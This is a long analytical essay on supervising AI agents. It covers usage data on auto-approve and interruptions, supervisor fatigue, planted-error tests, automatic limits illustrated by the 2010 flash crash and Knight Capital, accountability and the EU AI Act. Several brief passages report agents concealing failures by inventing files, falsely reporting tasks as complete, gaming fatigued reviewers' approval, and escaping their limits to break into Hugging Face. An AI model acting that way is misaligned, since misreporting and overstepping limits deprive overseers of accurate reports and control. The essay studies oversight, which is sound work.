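Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. This seems right, since nobody who reads every line can keep up with several agents. Tests are also a good way to check many things. Relying on the agent for unfamiliar subjects is harder to defend, because developers then trust it most where they are least able to find its mistakes. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit".

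Another developer gave the same request to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. This check helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

The interviews show how experienced developers say they supervise, but not how many errors they miss, because developers cannot report errors they never noticed. The findings are also ordered as they are partly because the interviewer asked what developers did before, during and after each run.

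### What the usage data show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of how people use agents, including Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but full auto-approve lets it act without asking. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times ran about 20 per cent of their sessions on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

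Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Anthropic counted a turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent. Anthropic concluded that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check each action before the agent takes it, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting.

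The Decoder summed up the same figures by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, because the rate nearly doubled but experienced users still interrupted only about one turn in 11.

The agent also stopped by itself. On complex tasks Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

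| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To offer a choice of approaches** | 35% | **To add missing technical context or corrections** | 32% |
| **To collect diagnostic information or test results** | 21% | **The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much** | 17% |
| **To clarify a vague request** | 13% | **They had enough help to continue alone** | 7% |
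| **To ask for passwords or access** | 12% | **They wanted to do the next step themselves** | 7% |
| **To get approval before acting** | 11% | **They had changed their requirements** | 5% |

An interruption therefore does not always mean that the user caught an error. If 32 per cent of experienced users' interruptions supplied context or corrections, such interruptions occurred in about 3 per cent of turns. Some of them supplied facts that the agent could not have known. The second most common reason for interrupting fits the interviews, in which developers noticed unusually long runs without following the agent's work closely. Anthropic describes the rising interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring, but people can notice that a program is slow without checking its work for errors.

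The agent's questions help in a different way, by bringing decisions to the user, as Want and colleagues hoped proactive systems would. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

The median Claude Code turn lasts around 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 per cent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there were fewer mistakes to correct, but they may also have stopped checking for them.

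Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. These figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes classified actions as involving a person when none was involved. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones.

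All these figures come from one company's models. Claude made many of the classifications, and Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying conversations to check the classifications because of privacy protections. The figures also don't show that experience changes people's behaviour. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These people may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Most importantly, Anthropic did not count the errors that users missed, so these data cannot show whether experienced users supervise better or worse than new ones.

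### Later data on who steers

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. The agent took around ten actions per request. It took about 12 for experts in the subject of the task and about five for novices, so the people best able to judge the agent's work also gave it the most to do between checks.

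Expertise seemed to help when things went wrong. Of the sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as failed tests, 15 per cent of experts' and 4 per cent of novices' ended in success verifiable from the records. Novices gave up on 19 per cent of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

If expertise helps people rescue a failing session, losing that expertise would matter. However, Claude judged each user's expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so rescuing a session might itself have made a user look more expert. The records also cover only trouble visible during the session. Anthropic could not tell whether people later used the code or threw it away, so a hidden error could have counted as a success.

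Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combined Claude Code records with productivity measures. It also found that most sessions were very short, while the top 0.1 per cent of agents ran for more than an hour. This confirms, with evidence from another company, that a few runs are long, but run times do not show whether anyone checked the results.

### Why approval rates tell us so little

The newsletter Resilient Cyber describes a 93 per cent approval rate as the headline number in how people respond to agents' requests for permission. This sounds like careless supervision, but a careful supervisor could have the same rate. Suppose two people each receive 100 requests, seven of which would do harm:

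| | Careful supervisor | Careless supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests refused** | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| **Harmless requests refused** | 0 of 93 | 7 of 93 |
| **Approval rate** | 93% | 93% |

We can't interpret the approval rate without knowing how many requests deserved refusal. If a supervisor approved 93 of 100 requests and 20 were harmful, she approved at least 13 harmful ones. If none were harmful, all seven of her refusals were mistakes.

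A change in the approval rate is equally hard to interpret, because approvals should rise as an agent improves or learns its user's preferences, but they also rise when the supervisor gets tired of reading. Review time is not much better as a measure, since one second is long enough to approve a request to list the files in a folder. Comparing the time spent on easy and difficult requests is more informative. A supervisor who spends no longer on a change to a payment system than on a spelling correction probably isn't reading either very carefully.

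Full auto-approve removes even this evidence, because the agent no longer makes requests that a supervisor could refuse. She may still be supervising, by setting strict limits beforehand and reading the finished work closely. Anthropic recommends against rules that would require approval of every action, because they would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. Its data support the claim about slowing people down better than the claim about safety, since they do not include accidents that an approval would have prevented.

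### Does supervising wear out the supervisor?

Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, who had argued against fully autonomous agents in 2025, wrote about supervised agents with Samir Passi in August 2026, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe how Bainbridge's problem might affect someone who works with agents all day. She collects less evidence, considers fewer alternatives and gets less practice at the work she is supposed to judge. The agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than she can read them. She gets used to approving them, and is then least prepared when something unusual happens.

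Developers often train models on people's reactions, which adds a problem that Bainbridge did not have to consider. If a tired supervisor approves work without checking it closely, the model may learn that her approval is enough. It could then learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, making her even less likely to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval but want correct work.

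A model might also learn which failures people tend to overlook. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by inventing files or substituting one source for another. This research makes the risk more plausible, but it doesn't show that deployed agents have learned to exploit tired supervisors.

The argument combines several kinds of decline. A supervisor may be tired, may be alert but not know what the agent has been doing, or may have lost the skill to recognise a mistake. Rest can cure tiredness, and time to read can restore her knowledge of the situation, but she needs practice to rebuild lost skill.

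The experiments by Endsley and Kiris and by Parasuraman and colleagues support the claims about attention and awareness. Mitchell and colleagues give less direct evidence for long-term loss of skill. They cite research reporting that extended use of AI can weaken skills and critical thinking, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with language models. But writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors a supervisor misses.

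They also rely on the interviews with developers, which Passi helped to analyse, so the two papers are not fully independent. The interviews took place only once, so they cannot show a decline. A developer who skims an agent's code may have already been skimming her colleagues' code five years ago. Developers said that code they hadn't written was harder to understand, but that happens the first time they use an agent and does not require a loss of skill.

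A direct test of skill loss measures people's unaided work before and after a long period with AI, and compares them with similar people who did not use it. At both points, doctors could look for tumours in scans, and programmers for faults in programs, with the two sets of material equally difficult. Both groups should know the work well at the start, because failing to learn a skill is different from losing one. Mitchell and colleagues worry about both, but failing to learn may be more serious for a profession, because if beginners hand the work to agents before they have learned to judge it, there will eventually be no experts to supervise the agents.

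Their slogan also overstates how much oversight erodes skill. A programmer practises many of the skills she needs when she reads every line an agent writes, works out why it is there and corrects what is wrong. She loses practice when she delegates the work and then skims the result. Whether her skill declines probably depends on how she supervises, so their remedies could help.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They note that search engine users only have to judge the pages they find, while agent users have to authorise actions and follow a plan as it unfolds. This difference does not rule out adaptation. Experienced Claude Code users supervise differently from new ones, which may be a sign of adaptation, though they may have been more trusting from the start.

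Another reply is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that an explanation can be wrong and can make people trust an agent too much. A better record also wouldn't help someone who is too tired to read it.

### Making supervision easier to do well

Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose make the supervisor think before she sees the agent's answer. She might list the parts of a program she expects a repair to affect, then compare her list with what the agent changed. Before she approves something important, the software could ask her what evidence would change her mind. These measures take time, so using them for every small action would reduce the number of agents she can supervise.

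A supervisor can save her attention for decisions that need it if software checks anything that does not require judgement and the agent finishes a logical unit of work before asking her to review it. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest limiting what an agent may do without approval, and asking a second person to check actions with serious consequences.

People would maintain their skill by regularly doing the work without AI. Bainbridge had similarly suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get little experience from the job. This is awkward for managers who buy an agent to save money, because they will see less need for practice the better it works.

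Employers can also provide breaks, rotate people between tasks and share long runs between several supervisors. They can stop rewarding people only for how much work they approve, and avoid assigning checks to anyone who benefits if the work passes, such as a programmer reviewing her own agent's work the evening before a deadline.

Mitchell and colleagues propose these measures and call for others to evaluate them. They accept that users may dislike software that makes them rely on it less. Recording how long people take to approve things is also a form of workplace surveillance, and an employee who knows that her manager measures reading time can leave the page open without reading it.

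### Planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether supervisors catch them. The share that supervisors catch under a realistic workload would be a much better measure than approval or interruption rates, because the researchers know how many errors they planted.

Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She mentioned a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. Researchers who plant errors to measure supervision should therefore plant only a few, or they may change the behaviour they want to measure. Supervisors should know that tests happen but not when. If a supervisor misses a planted error, the software must remove it before it can do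 harm.

The errors should resemble the ones agents make. Some should pass all the tests, since a failed test would alert the supervisor. Others should be in plans, in summaries that do not match the work, and in requests for permission. Researchers also need to count how often people reject good work, because someone who rejects everything would catch every error. They should also check whether the supervisor's correction fixes the problem, since the developers in the interviews found that agents often did not recover when redirected.

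A realistic workload includes the usual number of agents, the usual deadlines and the person's other duties. A programmer who reviews one change in a quiet room will probably catch more errors than she would on a busy afternoon with six agents waiting. Researchers could randomly vary the number of agents to see when the share of errors caught starts to fall.

Researchers could measure how often supervisors catch errors by planting some, and the study would not have to be very large. If supervisors catch about 80 per cent of planted errors, researchers need about 250 errors to estimate the rate to within five percentage points. Fifty programmers who each received one a week would receive 250 in five weeks, although researchers would need more if some programmers were much better at catching errors than others. Researchers can also plant as many serious errors as they need, whereas real ones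 may be too rare to study.

The study would have to last much longer to test whether skill declines. Researchers could randomly assign half the programmers to work without agents one day a week, and test how well everyone finds faults unaided at the start and after a year. If only the programmers without the weekly practice got worse, Mitchell and colleagues would be right about the danger, and the practice would be a remedy. If both groups kept their skills but missed more planted errors as their workload grew, employers should give each person fewer agents before paying for more training.

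The method's main weakness is that researchers can plant only errors they have thought of. They could reduce this weakness by using real mistakes that supervisors approved and someone discovered months later.

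## What supervision means when software acts faster than people

Rest breaks, practice and planted errors may help a supervisor notice more mistakes, but they do not help if the software finishes before she can react. Suppose a car's antilock brakes measure wheel speed and adjust the brake pressure ten times a second, and the driver needs half a second to respond. If she had to approve each adjustment, about five more would be due by the time she approved the first. If the brakes waited for her each time, they would work no faster than she could by pumping the pedal herself.

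A late approval from the driver could also do harm. Each brake adjustment changes the wheel speed that the system measures next, so a correction that was right half a second ago may be wrong now. If she approves lower brake pressure for a wheel that has already regained its grip, the car takes longer to stop.

The driver decides when to brake and where to steer, but engineers decided in advance how antilock brakes make each adjustment. These brakes are easy to test, and a sensor can detect when a wheel is about to lock. If the electronics fail, the car normally still has ordinary brakes. Few other fast systems have all these advantages.

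### Safe bounds

Tennenhouse proposed looser controls for software that nobody can specify precisely. These controls would guarantee only that the software stays within "gross bounds that are known to be safe", even if engineers could not predict exactly what it would do within those bounds.

At a waterworks, for example, software might keep the pressure between 3 and 6 bar by whatever method works best, while a mechanical valve opens at 7 bar regardless of what the software does. The operators need to know that the pipes can take the pressure and that the valve will open, but they do not need to follow the software's calculations. The pipes must also withstand any further rise in pressure while the valve opens. If the pressure can rise by 2 bar a second and the valve takes half a second to open, the pipes must withstand 8 bar.

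Knowing that the bounds are safe is harder. Every pump might stay within its own limits, but the power supply could still fail if they all started at once and nobody had set a limit for that. Tennenhouse offered the idea as a line of research and gave no example of a system that used it successfully, though stock markets have since tested something close to it.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and trades on an electronic exchange run by CME Group. On 6 May 2010, prices were already falling because of worries about European debt. Shortly after 2:30 p.m., shares and futures fell more than 5 per cent further within minutes, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and securities.

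One fund manager's automated program sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, FOW's trade press account of the regulators' final report. Many investors also leave stop-loss orders, instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. In a fast fall, one group of these sales can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

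CME Group had a safeguard against this. Its software paused trading if the waiting stop-loss orders would move the E-mini's price more than a preset 6 points in either direction. At 2:45:28 it paused trading for five seconds. The price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, as Duffy (2010) told the US Senate on the exchange's behalf. When trading resumed, the price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes.

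The pause could start without anyone at the exchange first working out why the price was falling. The regulators' staff did not release their final findings until 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

It is less certain whether the pause caused the recovery. CME Group (2010) said the pause led to the rally by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, but it had an interest in saying so. In May, the CFTC and SEC staff wrote only that the price rebounded afterwards. In a passage of the final report quoted by Drum (2010), they added that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause, which makes CME Group's explanation plausible. The fund manager's program also kept selling until 2:51, so the price did not recover simply because that program stopped. But this was a single event, and nobody can know what would have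 happened without the pause.

After the pause, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before, according to FIA, the futures industry's association. A second crisis, in individual shares, began at about 2:45, and some shares sold for a cent. The New York Stock Exchange automatically slowed trading in falling shares, but other exchanges did not have to follow. Some people thought the slowdown drove orders to exchanges with fewer buyers and made prices fall further, while others thought it attracted buyers. The regulators had not settled the question when they wrote their preliminary findings.

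### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. In July 2012 it set out to install new software on eight servers that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that turned the old code on.

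The old code split a large order into small ones. It was supposed to stop once it had traded enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count and had not retested the code. So when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders and did not stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. A person who took one second to approve each trade would have needed 46 days without a break. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

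Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up at the market opening in an account with a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring program did not display the limits or give automatic warnings, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

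Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. This activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that the team had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

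By the end, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the $2 million limit in less than a second. An automatic stop at that limit would have prevented nearly all the loss and given the team time to look for the cause. Some strategies in one of Knight's trading groups already shut down automatically at a preset loss.

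The main difference between the two cases is that the exchange's software only had to calculate whether a price would leave a fixed range, whereas Knight's staff were trying to understand a fault they had never seen while the firm lost $10 million a minute. Because they were diagnosing a live system, Knight's staff could also do harm by changing the wrong part of it, a risk that the exchange's safeguard did not have.

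The five-second pause helped the futures market because the market was short of buyers and the pause gave more of them time to arrive. Knight's server would have resumed the same mistake after a pause, so Knight needed a stop that lasted until a person restarted the system. Designers therefore have to choose how a system restarts as carefully as they choose when it stops. We cannot tell from these two cases how often automatic stops interrupt sound trading.

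### Trading halts

American markets also have rules for stopping all trading in shares. They depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen, as JD Supra summarises them:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| **7%** | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| **13%** | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| **20%** | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

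People set the rules in 2012, and machines carried them out on 9 March 2020, halting the markets. Nobody had to decide that morning whether the fall was justified, which would have been difficult and would have put whoever decided under great pressure.

The policy still contains many human judgements. A fall of 7 per cent stops trading at three o'clock but not at half past three, presumably because the market is about to close. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that in the hour after the share market closes, futures trading pauses for two minutes if prices move more than 3.5 per cent within an hour.

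The length of a halt determines who can use it. In five seconds, a trader can do little more than notice that the price has stopped, so the pause mainly gives other software a chance to respond. In 15 minutes, people can read the news, withdraw orders and switch off a faulty program, so they can briefly supervise the software again. But the longer halt also stops investors from selling when the bad news is real. After the 2010 crash, an advisory committee thought that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

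### Limits for software agents

People can set similar limits for software agents. The examples below are invented:

| Limit | What happens automatically | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Spending cap** | The payment service refuses anything that takes the day's total above $200 | $150 spent on the wrong product |
| **Restricted permissions** | The agent can read the customer database but not change it | Customers' details copied into an email |
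| **Reversible actions** | Deleted files stay in a recovery folder for 30 days | A file that someone needed before anyone restored it |
| **Required pause** | Outgoing mail waits until the user approves it | A mistake that the user approves without noticing |

A cap should usually apply to the total, not only to each action. Knight had a limit on the price of individual orders. It did not cover the 212 orders that caused the trouble, and even if it had, it could not have stopped a server from sending too many orders at reasonable prices. Even a cap on each agent's total may not be enough. A user who runs 100 agents with a daily cap of $200 each could lose $20,000 in a day. If she can afford to lose only $1,000, the agents need a shared cap.

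The maximum damage a fast system can do before someone stops it is roughly the rate at which it does damage multiplied by the time it runs. Suppose an agent can delete 1,000 records a minute and its supervisor checks it once an hour. She could lose 60,000 records before she noticed. If the database accepts only ten deletions a minute, she could lose 600. This limit reduces the potential loss without requiring her to check more often, and it need not slow the agent's other work.

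If software's actions are reversible, people have time to correct them before they become final. An agent might reorganise 5,000 files in a minute, but its user can have a month to put them back. The recovery period has to be longer than people take to notice the problem, so 24 hours is little use to someone who checks once a week.

Undoing an action can also be unfair to other people. After the crash of 2010, exchanges cancelled trades made at 60 per cent or more below the 2:40 p.m. price. An investor who had sold at 59 per cent below would have had to bear the loss, and one who had bought at 61 per cent below would have lost a bargain. CME Group called for uniform standards, set in advance, for cancelling such trades. Software agents will cause similar disputes. If an agent cancels a hotel booking by mistake, the hotel may give the room to someone else within an hour.

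When software must pause for a person's response, designers have to decide what it does if nobody answers. Going ahead once the time for a veto has run out, as at level 6 of the ten-level scale, may be right for closing a leaking valve but would be a bad rule for transferring someone's savings.

All these limits work better if something other than the agent enforces them, like the separate spending control that Foster proposed. Even so, preset limits can fail. *Agency and Agents* (Mollick, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past their limits and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Limits therefore need testing, much as engineers regularly open a relief valve to check that it still works. Someone who relies on a spending cap can have a test agent try to exceed it.

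### Is setting limits a form of supervision?

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that someone who sets limits and then goes to bed may still be exercising oversight, even though she is not supervising in the ordinary sense of watching. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles her correspondence. The agent deals with dozens of items an hour, so she would gain nothing from it if she had to approve each one. If she only looks at summaries later, she may discover harm that she can no longer prevent.

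Baum and colleagues start from Sheridan's account, in which supervisors of automatic systems plan the work, teach the machine, monitor it, intervene and learn for next time. Of these tasks, monitoring is the one people do worst and the one autonomous agents make hardest. They therefore want people to put more of their effort into planning and teaching before a run and learning after it.

Before the agent starts, the researcher writes what they call a "normative agenda". It has four kinds of content:

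- the purposes of the work, such as answering routine messages and arranging meetings;
- the boundaries of what the agent may do, such as never sending out unpublished manuscripts;
- the considerations it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, such as her duty to her students;
- the conditions under which it must stop and ask her.

Training can make the agent respond to this agenda, and restrictions inside and outside its software can enforce parts of it. Afterwards she reads what the agent did and revises the agenda. Suppose it declined a number of meetings in a week, and most of the people it turned away were students. Each refusal had a good reason, so none would have looked wrong on its own. A spending cap or a restricted permission would not have prevented this. When she sees the pattern, she realises that she never wrote down how much her students matter, and she adds this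 to the agenda.

Baum and colleagues present this as a complement to live intervention. The stopping conditions determine when a person comes back into the loop. Baum and colleagues also argue that the arrangement fits Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

Their account includes a useful test, under which a limit is real only if the agent's behaviour changes when the agenda changes. Antilock brakes pass an equivalent test, because they would behave differently if engineers had set them differently. Knight's $2 million limit fails, because the servers would have sent the same orders if someone had halved it or multiplied it by ten.

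### The cases nobody foresees

One objection is that nobody can foresee every case, so an agent will eventually meet one its instructions do not cover. If no person is watching when that happens, critics can say the oversight exists in name only.

Baum and colleagues accept the first part. They think no list of rules could be complete, because a fact that supports an action in one case may count against it in another. The researcher's agent may normally turn down requests from journalists, but not when the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. They propose treating the agenda as provisional. The agent should hand unfamiliar or uncertain cases to a person, who should correct the agenda when she finds a gap.

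This is a reasonable answer for small, repeated mistakes. A student who waits an extra week for a meeting has a legitimate complaint, but the researcher can apologise and change the instructions. The answer is much less satisfactory when the first mistake is irreversible. It also relies on the agent to recognise unfamiliar cases, and on the researcher to notice errors when she reads the records, though people often miss them.

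For irreversible harm, a better answer is to limit the consequences whatever the cause. Nobody at Knight foresaw that one server would run code abandoned nine years earlier, but an automatic limit on the firm's total position would have worked anyway. Someone only had to decide how much Knight could afford to lose. This approach works when a machine can measure the consequence, as with money, deleted records and water pressure. It does not work for a breach of confidence, because a single message can do all the damage.

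Baum and colleagues call the second part of the objection the "illusion of control". An organisation can produce written agendas and inspection records that satisfy a regulator but change nothing about what the software does. They admit that their requirements do not prevent this pretence, but argue that the requirements make it easier to detect, because people must be able to read the reasons behind the limits, compare them with what the agent did, and demand an answer from whoever set them.

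Knight is a good example of the danger. It inspected its work and revised its rules, but too narrowly each time. It had written procedures, periodic reviews and an annual certificate signed by its chief executive. The SEC found that the first review mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the system that sent the orders malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. It changed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

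Limits set beforehand can therefore count as supervision if they control what the software does and someone keeps checking whether they are right. A person who fills in a settings page once and never returns to it supervises much less. Baum and colleagues make the same distinction between exercising oversight and carrying out its steps without real attention.

Baum and colleagues also doubt that present agents meet these requirements. They cite tests that found 11 kinds of failure in working agents, including reporting a task as complete when it was not. A supervisor who relies on such reports will correct the wrong things, or nothing, so she needs records that the agent did not write. They conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses of agents until the requirements can be met.

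## Who answers for what a supervised agent does?

A researcher who sets limits for her correspondence agent and leaves it running overnight does not choose the messages it sends. If one causes harm, neither she nor the people who built the agent wrote it or saw it before it was sent. Someone still has to explain the message, repair the harm and perhaps pay compensation, and these duties may fall to different people.

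### Authorising a range of actions

Someone who declines an invitation herself is responsible for that refusal. If she tells an agent to decline anything that clashes with her teaching, she authorises a range of refusals and the agent decides which invitations fall within it. People can then ask whether the range was sensible, whether she knew what the agent could do, and whether she checked the results. She may be unable to explain a particular refusal because she may not know about it.

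Baum and colleagues argue that the supervisor is still answerable for what the agent does, even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They call this "strict moral answerability". Being answerable is different from deserving blame. A careful owner whose gentle dog bites a visitor may have done nothing wrong, but she still has to answer for the bite.

A human secretary would share the responsibility. The researcher could ask whether the secretary understood why a message mattered, and the secretary could answer for a careless mistake. Baum and colleagues point out that a conversation with an agent may not change how it behaves. An agent also can't pay compensation or lose its job, so people have to take on the secretary's share of the responsibility.

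Which people should do so depends on what went wrong. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. Suppose the agent turns down a funder who wanted to interview the researcher. There are four possible explanations:

- **Specification:** she never told the agent that funders matter.
- **Translation:** she said so, but the settings listed only one funder's address.
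- **Compliance:** the settings were right, but the agent declined anyway.
- **Inspection:** the log showed the refusal the next morning, when she could still have reversed it, but nobody read the log.

She should probably answer for the missing instruction, whoever wrote the settings should answer for the incomplete list, and the developer should answer for an agent that ignored a clear rule. It is harder to say who should answer for the unread log. If her university gave her a dozen agents and no time to read their logs, it bears much of the responsibility.

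### A mistaken message about rent

Suppose a letting agency uses a software assistant to chase late rent. A clerk asks it to remind everyone who is behind, and it sends 40 emails. It confuses a tenant who has always paid on time with another who has the same surname, and tells her father, who guaranteed her rent, that she owes $2,400 and could lose her flat.

| Who | Part in the mistake | What they could have done |
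|---|---|---|
| **User:** the clerk | Asked for the reminders | Checked the names first |
| **Supervisor:** the office manager | Set the assistant's limits | Required approval for messages to guarantors |
| **Deploying organisation:** the agency | Bought the assistant and gave it the tenants' records | Tested it on tenants with similar names and given staff time to check |
| **Developer** | Built the assistant | Made it match account numbers as well as names |
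| **Other people affected:** the tenant and her father | None | Nothing |

In a small agency, one person might be the clerk, the manager and the owner. The developer may be two companies, one that trained the language model and another that built the assistant around it.

The tenant has no settings to adjust and no way to override the assistant, and she may not learn that the message exists until her father rings her. An undo button would not change what he now thinks of her. A designer who thinks only about the clerk could easily count the outcome as a success, because the assistant got 39 of the 40 messages right and saved the clerk an afternoon, and the clerk can send a correction in a minute.

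A better design would start from her needs. The message would name someone at the agency whom she or her father could contact. That person could see which record the assistant had used, correct it and write to the father. The designers would also test the system with a few tenants, as ISO's concern for people affected by a system suggests.

The tenant shouldn't have to work out which of the four parties in the table made the mistake. It seems fairest for the agency to answer to her first, since it chose to use the assistant and holds her records, and then to recover its costs from the developer if the software was faulty. This is harder on a small agency with no influence over a large software company, so the agency needs a contract that makes the developer responsible for faults only the developer could have prevented.

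### Who takes the blame

The agency might instead blame the clerk for not checking 40 names. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the person nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers.

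One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, let the aircraft stall and did not recover. They made serious mistakes, but explaining the crash by those mistakes alone leaves out the design and training decisions that had left them so poorly prepared.

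Investigators do not always blame the person closest to the error. A technician at Knight Capital missed one of eight servers, but the SEC brought its case against the firm, which had no procedure for a second person to check his work. We can judge whether the clerk has become a crumple zone by comparing her share of the blame with her share of the control. If the agency expected her to send 40 reminders in five minutes, it effectively decided that nobody would check them.

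Ben Green (2022) extended the criticism to public policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and argued that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect of them. The experiments on missed errors support this conclusion. He also argued that such policies can legitimise flawed systems. Officials who would reject a system because of its mistakes may accept it once somebody promises that a person will correct them.

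Suppose a system handles 10,000 benefit claims a year and wrongly rejects 500. Staff review every rejection but catch only one mistake in ten, so the review helps 50 people. If officials approved the system because they were promised this review, the promise also contributed to the other 450 wrong rejections. Whether the public is worse off depends on the alternative, because staff working without the system might have wrongly rejected 600 claims.

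Green wanted institutions to take on more of the burden. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the decision before the agency went ahead.

A named supervisor can still be a safeguard, as she is for the 50 people whose claims she rescues. She also gives people like the tenant someone to complain to, and if she knows she will have to explain the system's mistakes, she has a reason to refuse a system that isn't ready. But she needs the authority to stop the system, enough time to examine its work, and records that let her understand what it did.

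It helps if the named person is senior. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises government bodies and large companies to appoint a named executive to be accountable for the risks of their own use of AI and for attacks by people who use AI. An executive, unlike a clerk, can delay a launch or hire another reviewer. But appointing one does not show that anyone will catch mistakes, so Green's demand for evidence still applies. One way to get that evidence would be to plant errors and see whether anyone catches them.

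### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act legally requires human oversight only for systems that it classifies as high-risk. One group of these is products, or safety components of products, that come under certain EU safety laws. The other is systems for use in eight listed areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

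- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated results;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action. But when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

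Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not list time separately, but a supervisor with no time to look at the system's work can hardly have the support she needs.

None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety laws. The letting agency's assistant would probably not be high-risk even then, because rent reminders are not on the list. The tenant would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection law.

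### Where the Act fits agents badly

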